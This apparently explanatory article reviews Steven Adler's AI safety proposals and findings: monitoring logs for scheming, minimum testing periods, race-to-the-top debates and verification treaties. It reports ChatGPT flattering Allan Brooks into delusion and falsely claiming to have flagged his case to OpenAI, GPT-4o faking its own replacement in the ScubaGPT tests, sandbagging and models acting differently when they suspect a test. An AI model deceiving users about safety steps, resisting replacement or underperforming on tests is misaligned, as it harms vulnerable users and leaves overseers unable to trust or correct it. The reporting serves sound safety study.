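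At a minimum, Adler wanted companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models, search the logs for signs of scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) and follow up on anything worrying. He thought they would soon also need real-time systems that could step in during the most urgent interactions. Checking logs later can't stop what a model has already done. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticized reading models' written reasoning and studying their internal workings on similar grounds, writing that "detection is not prevention". Real-time control partly meets that objection, but each false alarm may interrupt someone's work.

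Adler compared AI companies to biology labs, where a pathogen can escape before anyone sells a product, and contrasted them with carmakers, whose prototypes can't hit pedestrians while they stay on company grounds. One reader thought test aircraft would be a better comparison but considered the danger very likely, since AI systems that tidy up code already delete essential parts of it. Adler replied that he meant a company could breach containment irreparably.

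### The Allan Brooks conversations

Adler's next big investigation used a real conversation. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how, over 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks grew increasingly paranoid for around three weeks before he broke free of the delusion, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Adler read the whole exchange and published his analysis in October 2025.

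When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI. It later said, also falsely, that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was awaiting human review. ChatGPT repeated these claims so insistently that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT could now report conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that it could not.

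The false reports resemble ScubaGPT's fake handover, since in both cases the software claimed to have taken a safety measure when it hadn't. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT was trying to stay in use when it misled Brooks, so the case is not evidence of self-preservation. But it is relevant to a weakness of the June tests, in which Adler supplied the dishonest option. With Brooks, ChatGPT came up with the false claim on its own and repeated it to a person in distress.

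Adler also told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks repeatedly wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and quoting the chats, but got mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings. Adler recommended that companies staff their support teams properly, use the safety tools they already have, and nudge users to start new chats, because safeguards can weaken in long ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

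OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem with its AI agents in 2026. According to a letter to OpenAI from US congressman Greg Casar, its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the company let the evaluations continue both times. Adler has since written an essay, presumably about the same incident, that the Roots of Progress Institute lists as "OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered". Both cases support his view that monitoring has to include enforcement. A company needs to decide beforehand which alarms will make it stop and who has the authority to stop it.

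### Testing before release

More rigorous testing could have caught the ScubaGPT result, because Adler found it by testing. GPT-4o often took the pretend option, even though it nearly always called the scenario a test when he asked. The same approach would fail on a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because more such tests would only produce more good results. It could also mislead a company that tried only one version of the story, because GPT-4o's answers changed so much with the framing.

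In comments on the forum LessWrong, Adler wished that companies made more use of task-specific fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of a model to do a dangerous task as well as it can and then measure the result. He thought this might reduce sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* reports his concern that OpenAI might not be fully keeping its commitment to test such customised versions. The method wouldn't have helped much with ScubaGPT, because nobody doubted that GPT-4o could fake its replacement, and training a copy to do so would change the tendency that Adler wanted to measure.

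Adler also proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced models, in a 16 April article in *Clear-Eyed AI* subtitled "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had only three weeks to assess OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025, and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities or risks.

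A required minimum testing period is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage by testing less. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day. If one tests for eight weeks and the other for two, the careful company reaches the market six weeks after the other. If both have to wait eight weeks, neither loses ground by being careful.

A minimum testing period would make users wait longer for useful models and let developers outside the rule gain time on those inside it. A company could also do little for most of the period. Adler's subtitle addresses only the worry about falling behind competitors that face the same rule. Some of the delay may be avoidable, since he has noted that some companies already run safety tests during training and on nearly finished versions, though he agrees that this isn't sufficient. A minimum period would probably have made little difference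 to ScubaGPT. Forced-choice questions are quick to run, so if OpenAI missed the behaviour, it was probably not for lack of time.

Companies could agree to such a period without waiting for a law. Adler favours conditional commitments, in which one company promises to do something if named others do it too. He also wants companies to say whether they think a policy is harmful in itself or harmful to them only if they adopt it alone. A company that gives the second answer has no obvious reason to oppose a rule that binds its competitors as well.

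### A race to the top, or a floor

Anthropic has popularised the hope that competition will make AI safer through what it calls a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that it can be both safe and successful, and its rivals feel pressure to match it. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, published on 30 April, Adler accepts that this sometimes works. For example, when customers complain about unreliable models and one company finds a fix, its competitors have to find one quickly.

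Adler objects that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that every developer will be safe enough, which he calls the "adoption problem". Anthropic often cites its own safety framework as an example of the race to the top, but Meta took another 17 months to publish one. To Adler, that delay showed the race was slow. He wants governments to "lift up the floor" by requiring minimum safety practices of all leading developers. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed the race would be enough by itself.

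Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, he argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Adler's results partly support this, since o3, a more advanced OpenAI model, apparently didn't share GPT-4o's fault. But competition is best at correcting faults that customers can see. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, whereas a diver whose software had successfully faked its replacement would have no reason to complain until something went wrong.

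Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped earlier voluntary commitments to pause development. Anthropic ranked first with a C+. The grades are a panel's judgements, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the withdrawn commitments are easier to verify, and they are what one would expect if Adler's argument is right.

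Opponents of minimum legal requirements often point to the burden on companies. In July 2025 Adler challenged one version of this argument, the claim that more than 1,000 state AI bills threatened to hobble American innovation. By his count, 40% of the bills barely mentioned AI. That makes the 1,000 figure misleading, but it doesn't show how much the other 60% would cost companies.

A minimum standard also needs someone to check that companies meet it. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Outside evaluators could correct for this, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that their access before release still depends on the companies' goodwill. One interviewee said that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side",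 and attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators by autumn 2026, though doubts remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A legal right of access would free auditors from having to please the companies, but it wouldn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being audited.

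### Contain and verify

A national law would leave developers in other countries free to cut corners, and people commonly argue against any slowdown because they fear losing to China. Kevin Frazier, interviewing Adler for Lawfare in September 2025, remarked that Washington now seemed to care most about keeping pace with China and achieving AI dominance. Adler had addressed this on 22 May in *Contain and verify*, drawing on his time in OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. He argued that the US could build powerful AI first, and even safely, and still not have won.

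Adler's example is an AI system that can disrupt nuclear command and control. If China built one that worked even a small percentage of the time, the US would be in danger, however good its own system was. Each country therefore has an interest in the other never reaching certain capabilities, which is the "contain" part. The "verify" part is that each country needs a way to confirm that the other has stopped, because a rival that kept working in secret could overtake it or lose control of a system in its hurry to catch up. Adler called methods for confirming this "very understudied" and wanted heavy investment in them, along with treaties to enforce the result. He thought both countries would gain in the meantime from making the world less vulnerable to powerful AI and from cooperating on safety standards.

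One reader replied that China had no reason to yield. Adler suggested that the two countries could instead agree to develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration, so that neither would have to give it up altogether. Another reader thought that an agreement would have to bind everyone on Earth, and that no defence could work against an AI far beyond human intelligence. Adler answered that he wanted people who favour a race to see both how hard it would be to win and that the tools needed to win would also help the two sides avoid racing. This is a good argument for research on verification methods, but it gives neither government much reason to trust the other before those methods exist.

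This proposal is the least related to ScubaGPT of Adler's proposals. The tests examined how a model answered questions about diving software, while a treaty inspector would need to know whether a country was building a powerful model.

### How the press and OpenAI responded

The June tests got modest coverage. The news aggregator Ground News groups nine articles with Zeff's story, several of them short rewrites. One summary said GPT-4o had refused replacement "in order to protect itself", which presents the disputed motive as fact. Another, from Costa Rica, said ChatGPT "prioritizes its survival over preventing damage to users", though it called this conclusion nuanced and mentioned that it came from simulations.

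Headlines left out more. Audacy's was "ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user", which did not indicate that the model was playing a part, and the article opened by saying that Adler thought ChatGPT capable of doing whatever it needed to preserve itself. Further down, the article described the two options and quoted his caveat about test awareness. It also mentioned that Anthropic's Claude had reportedly resorted to blackmail a month earlier, which probably made the diving software result seem part of a trend. iAfrica explained the role-play clearly but wrote that GPT-4o kept control in "up to 72% of scenarios", although the figure is an average share of runs.

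OpenAI did not immediately comment. Adler told Zeff that he hadn't shared the work with the company before publishing it, so its staff had little time to examine the tests before the first stories appeared. Eastgate Software summarised the story on its blog and wrote that OpenAI "declined to comment", which suggests a deliberate refusal. None of this coverage includes a substantive reply from OpenAI, though the company responded to Adler's findings about Brooks four months later.

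Some reports also mentioned Adler's existing dispute with OpenAI. He and other former employees had signed an amicus brief, a court submission from people who are not parties to the case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The brief criticised OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit roots, and Adler discussed it at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. Readers may reasonably consider that dispute when judging his interpretation of the results. It matters less for the percentages, which others could check by running similar tests.

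Most of the response to the tests came from journalists, with some discussion among readers online. Later the same month, Anthropic published its tests of 16 models, which gave researchers who wanted to study self-preservation more material.
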